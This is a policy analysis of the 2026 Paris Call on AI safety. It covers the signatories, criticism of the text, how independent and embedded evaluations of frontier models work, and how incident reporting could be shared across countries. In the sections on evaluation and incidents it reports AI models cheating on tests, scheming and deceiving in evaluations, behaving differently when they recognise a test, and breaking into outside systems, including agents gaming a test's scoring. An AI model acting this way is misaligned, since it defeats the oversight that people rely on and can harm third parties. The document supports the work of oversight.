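Nobody seems to have explained publicly why Bahrain and Denmark disappeared. Their signatories' rank does not explain it, because Bahrain's was its foreign minister, as was that of Türkiye, which stayed on the list, and Denmark's was its prime minister, Mette Frederiksen. The Finnish president's office lists both countries, but it last changed its page on the day of the launch, so they could have withdrawn later. On 28 September Eriksen still named Frederiksen among the signatories and printed the original list. Norwegian journalists would probably have noticed if she had withdrawn from a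 Norwegian-led initiative within days, so an error in the later list seems more likely. The count at the end of September was therefore probably 24 countries and the Commission, but 22 remains possible, and more may have signed since.

More than half of the signatory countries are European, but only eight of the EU's 27 members were on the first list. Later additions brought that number to 12, with Sweden, Poland and Italy among those still missing. Von der Leyen signed as head of the Commission, which does not make the other member states signatories. No Latin American country signed, although the leaders wrote of "countries across all regions".

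The signatories also differ in authority. Eighteen of the 21 national signatories were heads of state or government, while foreign ministers signed for Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Latvia's signatory was its president, who does not run the government.

France was the most important addition because it is home to Mistral, Europe's leading AI developer, which Eriksen's article describes as still a fraction of the size of the largest American companies. Macron was missing from the first list but joined within three days. The other large countries Stanciuc listed as absent were the United States, China, the United Kingdom, Japan and India. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, had said that week that he wanted to broker his own global AI agreement during the UK's coming G20 presidency. Washington opposes global controls and Beijing is open to oversight within the UN, according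 to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026).

### Is the text too weak?

Aguirre responded on 24 September to the whole week of speeches at the UN. He welcomed calls for "pacing, coordination, and capacity-building", the last two of which are in the Call, but he thought the situation required more. He listed four measures that every country should enact and enforce immediately. The first was a licensing system that would require companies to guarantee, before development and again before release, that their systems were controllable and safe. The second was to make companies liable for harm, and their executives criminally liable if the harm was significant. The third was to halt development of the most dangerous capabilities, above all recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. The fourth was to shut companies out of the market if they could not meet basic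 safety requirements.

Mark Brakel, the institute's director of policy, replied to the Call four days later. In the title of his statement, he demanded pressure on AI companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately.

Aguirre's demands expose a real weakness in the Call: the leaders asked companies to act and UN members to explore, but promised nothing about their own markets. A government could meet each of his demands at home, even with no frontier company on its soil, because such a company will usually want to sell there. Støre could ask the Norwegian parliament to keep an untested model off the Norwegian market, and the EU could do the same with far greater effect.

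His list has difficulties too. Nobody can currently guarantee that a frontier model is controllable, so a strict licensing system of this kind would amount to a ban on new ones, which many governments that signed the Call would have refused to sign.

Two Norwegian professors gave Eriksen a different kind of criticism. Malcolm Langford, who teaches law at the University of Oslo, described the Call as a promise to want to make rules, though the text arguably falls short of a promise. He thought politicians needed to show they were acting but knew they had no power over American companies.

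Morten Goodwin, a professor of AI at the University of Agder, said that a signature from Støre or any other leader does not control what an American company researches. He allowed that such appeals might be useful in the long run, but said the AI race was happening now. Unlike Aguirre, he also thought Europe was too inclined to regulate instead of innovating. He supported regulating the large technology companies but wanted more innovation as well. More European innovation might give European governments more influence over frontier AI, though it would take years and leave them with more companies to control.

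The usual reply to complaints like these is that a mild text draws more signatures. Støre got one of his most important signatures faster than he would have for a draft law. He told Zeff and colleagues that Mark Carney answered "Of course. We're in" within 10 minutes of his text message.

Earlier declarations give the reply some support. The Bletchley declaration listed "appropriate human oversight" among many matters that needed attention, as Computer Weekly reported. That wording is softer than the Call's "must remain", and the 28 governments that signed the declaration included the United States and China. A statement on inclusive and sustainable AI from a Paris summit in February 2025, unrelated to the later Paris Call, had even more signatories. The list that the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published has at least 46 countries, including China, India and Japan.

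The comparison is rough, because those governments had a summit to prepare for, while Støre and Stubb gave the governments they approached about a week. It also shows that mild wording does not guarantee signatures. MIA's *US and UK opt out of international call for regulated AI use* reported that the United States and the United Kingdom declined even the Paris statement. The United States had signed at Bletchley under President Joe Biden and refused in Paris under Donald Trump, so the change of president probably mattered more than the wording.

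Softening the Call may therefore have helped to win over Singapore, Kenya or the United Arab Emirates, but was never likely to win over the United States. The leaders could have kept their cautious request to UN members and still pledged that their own countries would require testing before companies offered a frontier model there. They might then have lost some of the 20 countries they started with, particularly those competing for AI investment.

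## What would mandatory testing and independent evaluation require?

A government that wanted to make the Call's first request binding would have to decide what counts as a test, who may run it and what happens after a bad result. Companies and outside evaluators have partial answers to the first two. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4, released in 2023, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have now agreed to let evaluators work inside their offices. But in September 2026, Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* that there were no standards yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

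### An evaluation step by step

Testing starts with choosing which risks to look for, because nobody can test a general-purpose model for everything it might do. Evaluators usually describe a route to harm, such as an amateur making a virus with the model's help, and work out which step the model would have to make easier. For GPT-5, OpenAI had outside teams examine how long the model could work on its own, whether it would deceive people or undermine their oversight, how well it could plan laboratory work, and whether it could carry out cyberattacks. The choice of risks matters because a model can pass every test and still have a dangerous ability that no one looked for.

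Testers next check for dangerous abilities by turning off the model's safeguards, giving it software tools and letting it try each task many times. A poor score may mean that the model lacks the skill or that the testers didn't try hard enough to bring it out. A good score can also mislead, because models sometimes cheat, for instance by finding the answers instead of solving the problem. In late 2025 NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, encouraged evaluators to look for cheating in their test transcripts and share what they found.

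To test for misbehaviour, evaluators give a model an ordinary-looking task that includes a chance to deceive the user or exceed its permissions, and count how often it takes the chance. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* includes a July 2026 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 for deception, sabotage and scheming, which is the covert pursuit of goals that the developer did not intend. Apollo, which specialises in evaluating such behaviour, compared the model with other recent OpenAI models and with pre-release versions of GPT-5.6. A comparison is often more informative than a single figure, because nobody knows what rate of deception in an artificial scenario would be safe.

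The testers then turn the safeguards back on and test them. A company may argue that a model that could help with a cyberattack is safe to release because its filters will block such requests. Testers check this by making harmful requests in many forms and counting how many succeed. They can also check whether the company's monitoring system detects known examples of misbehaviour.

The written report has to let a reader judge the conclusion. It should state which version of the model the evaluators tested, how many times and with what access, and what they left out. For example, METR (2026) published a review in May of Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, based partly on a staff survey. METR thought the survey gave little evidence, partly because of its small sample and coarse questions, and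 noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but based on other evidence, including its own tests, so a reader who saw only the two conclusions would have missed the disagreement about the survey.

Finally, someone has to decide whether to release the model. At present the company normally decides, and it can go ahead, add safeguards, limit access or hold the model back. An evaluator may be able to publish an unwelcome finding but cannot stop a launch. A company that has spent heavily on a model will be tempted to interpret a borderline result in its own favour. If legislators want testing to do more than inform people, they will have to set a threshold in advance and give someone the authority to act on it.

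### How much can a clean test prove?

Suppose testers run a model 300 times in situations where it could break a rule, and it never does. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of 300 clean runs in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. So at the usual standard of 95% confidence, the testers can rule out rates above roughly 1% but nothing lower. The general rule is that after n independent runs without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 divided by n. (The 3 comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for the failure rate p, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.)

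A model that failed 1% of the time would fail 10,000 times in a million uses. The 1% is an upper limit, and the true rate may well be zero. But lowering the limit to one in a million would take three million runs without a failure, independent of one another and similar to real use. Both conditions are hard to meet. Testers who run the same scenario 300 times learn mostly about that scenario.

Some important failures occur in far fewer than 1% of runs. In July, Anthropic's first search found three intrusions in more than 141,000 test transcripts. If each intrusion took up one transcript, the rate was about one in 47,000, and testers who made 300 similar runs would have had less than a 1% chance of seeing any.

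More common failures are easier to find, but testers can still miss them. Suppose one model cheats on its tasks in 60% of runs and another in 0.8%. A handful of runs would expose the first, but about one in 11 teams that ran the second 300 times would see no cheating.

Even an accurate percentage applies only to the scenarios tested. Multiplying it by the number of people who use the model would be a mistake, and so would treating cheating on a task as equivalent to breaking into a company.

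The best evidence of rare failures is probably in a company's own records, which can cover millions of runs. An evaluator needs much more access to search those records than to run a few hundred tests.

### What "sufficient access" can mean

Evaluators with the least access use the finished product as a customer would. They can see how well its safeguards work, but when the model refuses a request, they often cannot tell whether it could have carried out the task. Their testing also comes too late, because the public already has the model.

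A company can instead hand over a model for testing before launch. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside assessors of its o3 model had received the final release candidates and some early checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during development. It had worked with the American and British government institutes as well as private evaluators. Early checkpoints may show when an unwanted behavior appeared. But evaluators learn little this way about the company itself, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model or how staff respond to an alarm. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes this argument and adds that a test of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development.

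Some evaluators can also read a model's chain of thought, the text it produces as it works through a problem. This can help them tell a mistake from a deliberate deception, although the text does not always accurately show how the model reached its answer. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' chains of thought.

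Companies can also give evaluators access to documents. For a review in March, METR (2026) read an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Evaluators can find weak arguments in such a report, but they will not learn from it about anything the company failed to notice or chose to omit.

The deepest access includes training records, internal logs and conversations with staff. With these, evaluators can search for rare failures and check whether the company follows its own procedures. They still can't see whatever the company withholds, and they may lack simpler kinds of access. When METR examined Anthropic's research in the autumn of 2026, it saw test scores for unreleased models and interviewed researchers. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try those models. A law that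 required "sufficient access" would therefore have to list the kinds of access it covers, since an evaluator can have one without another.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outsiders "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun work on those terms. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people and that Anthropic supplies their equipment and workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto the team's conclusions but can require it to remove certain sensitive information.

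Three weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) showed how much that last power matters. It examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier rate. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, pointed out that the benchmark data were compatible with most of the range from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the method. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, but the company's terms allowed METR to disclose this and to indicate which conclusions depended on the missing material.

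Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details could show other companies how to speed up. That is a good reason in this case, because instructions for faster AI research are among the last things people worried about the pace of development would want published, but readers still have to trust METR.

They did learn some things that they could not have learned from Anthropic. In August, the company told the public that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version of the same document described a speed-up above that level as plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed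 the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic had stronger rights over an earlier METR review, which it could have blocked altogether. It asked for no redactions, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), probably because the three reviewers had worked only from an internal report, while the team studying research speed had seen the company's most valuable data. Deeper access gives a company more to redact, so a government that demanded such access would also need rules on what companies may withhold and from whom. A regulator bound to secrecy could see evidence withheld from the public.

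OpenAI followed with four agreements, which it announced on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The evaluators' announcements and the quotations collected in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) show that the terms differ.

| Evaluator at OpenAI | What it will examine | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
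| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second study, of its monitoring, is planned | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks; no publication of results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

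(Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward, and a run is one continuous stretch of it.)

OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. The rule on interviews is stricter. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, although it may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. This prevents evaluators from publishing rumours, but it also gives OpenAI some control over what they can report from conversations with staff, which are often the quickest way to learn about undocumented problems.

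Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* discloses the pilot's limits. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access, and Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Its unredacted findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, although Altman had pledged employee-level access on 12 September. Mowshowitz was pleased with the choice of evaluators but concluded that the arrangements fell short of the pledge.

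### Who pays, and who is independent?

Anthropic's criteria for a good evaluator include having no equity in the company and not depending on it financially. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company will nevertheless pay the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, though it said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its autumn assessment, but *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) notes that it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI either.

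*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not, and argues that money is only part of the problem. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, which an accountant auditing a client would probably have to avoid. Gyges also objects that METR has too few people and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. The objection about social ties looks weaker after METR's criticisms of Anthropic's reports in May and November. The objection about authority is hard to answer under any voluntary arrangement, and it is a good argument for putting evaluators' access into law.

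Qualified evaluators are in short supply. *The situation we are in* quotes a statement describing METR and other independent organisations as "woefully under-resourced" for the scale and pace of AI development. METR's autumn assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for 11 weeks, or about half a year of one person's work, to study one question at one company. If every country that signed the Call demanded its own evaluation of every frontier model, there would not be nearly enough qualified people to do the work.

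It is also unclear whether evaluators can audit anything yet in the sense that accountants do. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who writes about AI risk, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she observes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and that companies do not make standard safety claims that others could check. She thinks evidence should be public so that the science can develop.

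Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) offers a partial answer. It suggests that developers make specific claims about safety, which evaluators then try to confirm or refute. One claim Apollo will examine at OpenAI is that models have not tried to subvert their developers' control during internal use. One clear case in the logs would disprove this, but finding none would not fully prove it, for the same reason that 300 clean runs do not. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has stressed another requirement, that other people should be able to repeat the tests. Redactions make tests difficult to repeat.

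### What testing can miss, and what it can cause

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) refers to earlier work with OpenAI in which this happened. This undermines a good result more than a bad one, because a model that behaves well in a test may be less careful afterwards. Cotra adds that it is hard to tell whether a company's training has made a model safer or only taught it to do well on the published tests.

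Evaluators can make their scenarios more realistic, or read the model's reasoning for signs that it suspects a test. They can also rely more on records of real use, where there is no test to recognise. These measures help, but realistic tests cost more to build, and a more capable model may notice smaller clues. It is also dangerous for a model to mistake a real situation for a test, as Anthropic's models did when they treated real computers as part of an exercise. Training a model to behave the same way whether or not it thinks the situation is real would address both problems if developers could do it reliably.

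Testing before release can also come too late, because a model could do serious damage while its developer is using it internally, for instance to help train its successor. A law could require tests before any internal use, but developers make many versions of a model, and weeks of outside testing for each would nearly halt their work.

METR's pilot in February and March suggests a more practical approach. METR examined the most capable models inside four companies at a set time of year, whether or not any was about to be released. Regular inspections like this, with extra tests before a company first gives its own staff a much stronger model, would cover most of the gap. The public might still learn little. For example, OpenAI will let Transluce study at least one internal-only model, but Transluce cannot publish the results.

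The tests themselves can also be dangerous. The 2026 break-ins happened during evaluations, some of which outsiders ran or helped to run. Requiring more tests by more organisations would create more occasions for such accidents. Evaluators who hold unreleased models or company secrets are also attractive targets for thieves. In an August security update, METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to some of its paid access to public models in March and probed its systems in May. METR believed they had obtained no sensitive information, and its first scan had found no sign of AI agents hacking third parties during its evaluations.

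Most of this is manageable with ordinary care. Testers can cut a test network off from the internet and check that it is cut off. They can watch a run as it happens and be ready to halt it. To test whether a model could help make biological weapons, they can ask it to plan an experiment without anyone making a dangerous organism. A law could require both companies and evaluators to take such precautions, perhaps with licences for the riskiest work. Skipping the tests would be worse, because a company would then probably discover a dangerous ability by accident, with fewer precautions in place.

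### Where the law already requires testing

The European Union imposes the clearest legal duty. Article 55 of its AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" to evaluate it using state-of-the-art methods. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do harm. A model falls into this category by default if its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations, and the European Commission can add others. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025. The Act gave the Commission powers to enforce it from August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, so a bad evaluation can have consequences that the Call's signatories never mention.

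The Act is brief about methods, and a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 fills in the detail. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assess four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. They also agree to report the results to the Commission's AI Office and to have independent outsiders test the model. The two main exceptions to outside testing are for a model that is at least as safe as another that has already been through the process, and for a company that searches for a qualified evaluator and cannot find one. Because there are so few evaluators, the second exception could apply often. A company can refuse to sign, as Meta did in 2025, but it must then show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

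Other laws are narrower. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a frontier model, to summarise their catastrophic risk assessments and the role of any outside evaluators. The law mainly requires disclosure, and companies largely choose their own tests. Since 2023, China has required many public generative AI services to undergo a security assessment before launch, but the rules mostly concern forbidden content.

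For the 12 EU members among the signatories, the first request therefore adds little to what their law already requires of companies. It would add more in countries such as Canada, Australia or Kenya, if their governments turned it into law. These countries could share test results instead of each building a separate testing system. The governments that signed the Seoul statement in 2024 had already promised to develop "interoperable" safety testing, Computer Weekly reported, which would let one country use another's results. A government without its own institute could then require a company to produce a recognised evaluation before selling a model there.

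The signatories could also go beyond EU law in two ways. They could require independent evaluation without the code's exceptions, at least for the most capable models. And they could require testing before internal deployment, which EU law only partly covers because its duties mostly depend on a model being placed on the European market. The second change would be much harder to enforce from abroad, because a government can keep an untested model off its own market but has little power over one that a California company uses only internally.

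## How could countries share incident reports and access to expertise?

Even a government with no power over a foreign AI company needs to know when one of the company's models does something dangerous. The leaders' second request covers shared incident reports and access to expertise. These belong together because a report is of little use to a ministry where nobody can interpret it.

### Existing reporting rules

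Several legislatures already require AI companies to report incidents, but only to authorities in their own jurisdictions. Under the EU AI Act, an incident is serious if an AI system directly or indirectly causes a death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Companies with the most capable general-purpose models must report such incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act with the July 2026 amendments, confirms that this duty also applies to American companies that put a model on the EU market.

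The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets the exact deadlines. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a summary by the law firm act legal, lists them as two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. The company then sends an update every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. A company that has not signed the code has no fixed deadline, although the AI Office could reasonably use the code to judge which delays are "undue".

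The Act has a separate reporting duty for "high-risk" systems, such as AI that screens job applicants. The European Commission (2025) drafted guidance on this duty and tried to align it with the work of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, notes that the high-risk rules start to apply only in December 2027, or in August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

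New York's RAISE Act takes its definition of a "critical safety incident" almost word for word from California's SB 53 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025; New York State Senate, *An act to amend the general business law*, 2026). New York's reporting deadline is much shorter (New York State Senate, *Section 1422*, 2026).

| Rule | What counts | Deadline | Recipient | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
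| EU AI Act and code, most capable general-purpose models | The serious harms above; the code also lists serious cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Duty since August 2025, EU enforcement since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The same serious harms | 15 days at most; 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure | Regulator in the country where the incident happened | High-risk rules from December 2027 or August 2028 |
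| California, SB 53 as enacted | Death or injury from loss of control, or from theft of or tampering with a model's weights; catastrophic harm; some deception of the developer | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority such as the police | Since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | 72 hours; 24 hours for the same imminent risks | An office in the Department of Financial Services | From 1 January 2027 |
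| OECD common reporting framework | Events in which AI causes harm, or plausibly could | None | None fixed | Voluntary, published in February 2025 |

(A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone who has them can run the model.)

The definitions of a reportable incident matter more than the deadlines. In California and New York, catastrophic harm means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Deception counts only if a model uses it to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Anthropic's four intrusions would probably not have qualified, because they caused no known injuries or lasting harm and the company did not report that the models had deceived it. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is a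 closer case because the agents were trying to fool the test's scoring, but OpenAI would have been the first to judge whether the risk of catastrophe had increased.

The EU code fits these events better. It lists cyberattacks, and act legal notes that its duties apply throughout a model's life, including before release. A company could still argue that no serious harm followed. The leaders cited the summer's intrusions as a reason to act, yet a shared system using the American definitions would have missed most of them.

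A short deadline also doesn't help if nobody notices the incident. In both states, the clock starts when the company discovers the incident or, in New York, when it has good reason to believe one happened. Anthropic found its January intrusion in August, so even a 72-hour rule would not have produced a report before then. Both laws cover only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so they exclude equally capable models that needed less computing.

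The OECD framework could help governments compare reports without first agreeing on one law. It is essentially a common form with 29 items, seven of them compulsory. Regulators in Brussels and Sacramento could keep their own deadlines and still describe an incident in the same terms. But they would need legal authority to send the form abroad, which the OECD cannot give them.

### What aviation and nuclear safety offer

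Countries have shared the findings of air accident investigations for more than 70 years. Under the 1944 Convention on International Civil Aviation and its Annex 13, the country where an aircraft crashes leads the investigation. It must promptly notify the airline's home country and the countries that registered, designed and built the aircraft. Each may send a representative, who can examine the wreckage and see the evidence. The investigators should produce a preliminary report within 30 days and, if possible, a final one within a year, although many final reports take longer.

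The investigations' sole purpose is to prevent further accidents. Courts can assign blame separately, but the annex restricts the use of cockpit recordings and similar evidence so that pilots and engineers will speak openly to investigators. The annex also covers "serious incidents", in which an accident very nearly happened.

Countries could investigate AI incidents much as they investigate air crashes, with both the developer's country and the victim's taking part. But a crashed aircraft is usually in the country that investigates it, while most of the evidence of an AI incident is in the developer's records. A government investigating an attack on one of its banks could find that nearly everything it needed was on servers in California. Computer records are also easier to lose than wreckage. Companies that follow the EU code must keep their documentation for at least five years, and other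 countries could adopt the same rule without a treaty.

The nuclear system is designed to warn neighbours quickly. After the Chernobyl disaster in April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing publicly for two days, until after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. That September, states adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which requires a country to notify others "forthwith" of an accident that may send a significant amount of radioactive material across a border. The country can contact them directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. Each country names a contact point available at all hours, and it can mark the information it sends as confidential.

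Governments could easily copy the contact points and set them up within months. The convention's weakness is that the country that has the accident decides whether it is significant enough to report, and the treaty has no penalty for staying silent. Other countries can at least detect radiation from an accident that goes unreported. Two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models broke into noticed nothing until Anthropic told them, so governments sharing reports of AI incidents would depend much more on the developer's honesty and the quality of its monitoring.

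### A hypothetical incident

Suppose a company in California is testing an unreleased agent. The agent reaches the internet through a badly configured connection, breaks into a hospital network in Nairobi and locks the staff out of patient records. No government has adopted the timetable below, though most of it has a precedent in aviation, nuclear safety or existing AI law.

Within an hour of the first alarm, the company stops the test, preserves its records and calls the hospital, which disconnects the affected machines. By the fourth hour, the company has told the American contact point which model was involved, what it reached and whether it has stopped. The American contact point passes this information to its Kenyan counterpart by the sixth hour, and a Kenyan cybersecurity team goes to help the hospital.

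Within 24 hours, a shared office sends a warning to the other member countries and to all frontier developers. The warning leaves out the hospital's name but describes the agent's behaviour and the kind of connection it used, so other companies can search their records for similar activity. The developer files a written report within 72 hours. Evaluators from both countries then read the full records under a duty of secrecy and share preliminary findings after 30 days. They publish how the break-in worked only after the hospital and others with the same weakness have had time to fix it. Patient data and the details of the model's training stay confidential permanently, but the developer's identity should eventually be disclosed because other customers need to know whose model was involved.

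Under California's present law, the company might not have to report this at all. The 24-hour rule applies only to critical safety incidents, and the attack probably does not count as one if it has not yet injured a patient. Even if it has, the statute lists only state bodies and the federal government as authorities to which California may forward the report, so Kenya would have to rely on the US government or the company. New York may send reports to "other governmental entities", which might include foreign governments, but its law is not yet in effect and no official has tested that reading.

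### Why reports may not arrive

Explaining why a model misbehaved can reveal how its developer built it. California and New York therefore exempt incident reports from their public records laws and plan to publish only anonymised, combined information each year. This protects trade secrets but gives foreign governments very little information. Anonymity is especially limiting because there are so few frontier developers that a useful description of an incident may identify the company. A better compromise would be to send every member a short warning and reserve the full record for evaluators bound to secrecy.

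Companies also fear that their reports will be used against them in lawsuits. The European Commission has said that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, though act legal doubts whether this will hold in practice. A legislature could bar claimants from using the report itself in court but let them prove the same facts from other evidence. If they couldn't use other evidence, a victim could lose compensation because the company had reported the incident. Penalties for failing to report also need to be large enough to influence companies. California's maximum is $1 million per violation and applies only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so it is less than 0.2% of even the smallest company's annual revenue.

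Some reports would be dangerous in the wrong hands, because an exact account of a break-in also shows how to repeat it. Security researchers usually tell the affected organisation first and publish after it has fixed the flaw. Countries could do the same for cyber incidents, but if a model had helped design a biological weapon, they should never circulate the technical details widely. The Paris Call, which the Dutch government published as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), favours rapid alerts that build on existing cybersecurity arrangements. This makes sense because national cybersecurity teams already exchange sensitive warnings every day.

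Reports of near misses are the hardest to collect, since a company can usually keep quiet about an event that hurt nobody. Under the EU code, companies include near-miss data when they report a serious incident, which is too late to warn of that incident. In November, António Guterres asked for more openness about near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The signatories of the Paris Call also recognised the value of sharing "material precursor signals of serious harm", but they agreed only to explore whether a new mechanism would help.

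American aviation offers a more practical model. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots and others, removed their names and circulated the lessons. The aviation regulator generally waives its penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days. This works partly because NASA does not regulate airlines. A national AI institute without enforcement powers could do the same job, provided that companies could not escape responsibility for recklessness by reporting it quickly.

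Reports can also come from people other than the company's management. The code's signatories must watch the media, research papers and incident databases, and let users and other outsiders report problems, as the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) summarises. California and New York accept reports from the public. SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job includes managing the risk of critical incidents, though other staff have some protection under general Californian law. Governments that signed the Paris Call promised secure channels for employees and other people with reasonable concerns, which would include an engineer who found a problem outside his job.

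### What countries without a frontier developer lack

*Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI during the UN's high-level week. Nearly all of them govern countries without a frontier AI developer. These countries' most basic shortage is of people who can evaluate AI models. A good evaluator needs to understand both the models and a field such as computer security or biology, and AI companies can pay such a person far more than a health ministry can.

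National AI safety and security institutes have begun to pool their staff and methods. In 2024, ten members founded what is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Five of them were among the Call's first signatories: Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the EU (through the Commission). In one joint exercise, institutes tested two models in ten languages, including Swahili and Malay, and found that safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker in languages other than English.

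This work shows that smaller countries have something to offer in return. A UN-backed panel of scientists found that models can be less safe in many languages, from African languages to Caribbean creoles, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). A laboratory in San Francisco may have few people who can tell whether a model gives dangerous medical advice in one of these languages. Kenyan evaluators could test for this and share their results with other countries, and in exchange receive results on cyberattacks or biological weapons from institutes that specialise in them.

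Such exchanges depend on institutes being willing to share. The Paris Call's signatories agreed to publish the "non-sensitive" findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository of results and testing tools. That would spare a small country from repeating many tests. But the most sensitive findings are often the ones a government most needs, so the network would also need a confidential channel, and its members would have to decide which governments to trust with it.

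Evaluators also need permission to test some models. Anyone can download and test an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights, but most leading American models run only on their developers' or partners' computers. The company may close the account of a customer who keeps asking such a model for help with cyberattacks. The American and British institutes have agreements that give them earlier and deeper access. Other countries could negotiate for their own evaluators to join the institutes' tests, which would be less work for the company than a separate evaluation for each government.

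Countries could also use their power as buyers. allAfrica reports that Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wants to make buying a model conditional on being able to cut it off in an emergency. A government could also demand access for its evaluators as a condition of purchase. Barbados alone is a small customer that a company could do without, so Caribbean or African governments would have more influence if they bought together.

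Testing also requires computing power, so participants at November's summit in Barbados proposed regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips that run most AI models. According to Xinhua, governments, businesses and philanthropies would work together to give countries access to a basic level of computing power through these pools. Testing needs a fairly modest amount. An open-weight model with a trillion weights, each stored in one byte, takes up 1,000 gigabytes, so 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each could hold it, with a little room left for the test itself. Testers would want several times that many chips to run many trials at once, but training a frontier model would take vastly more.

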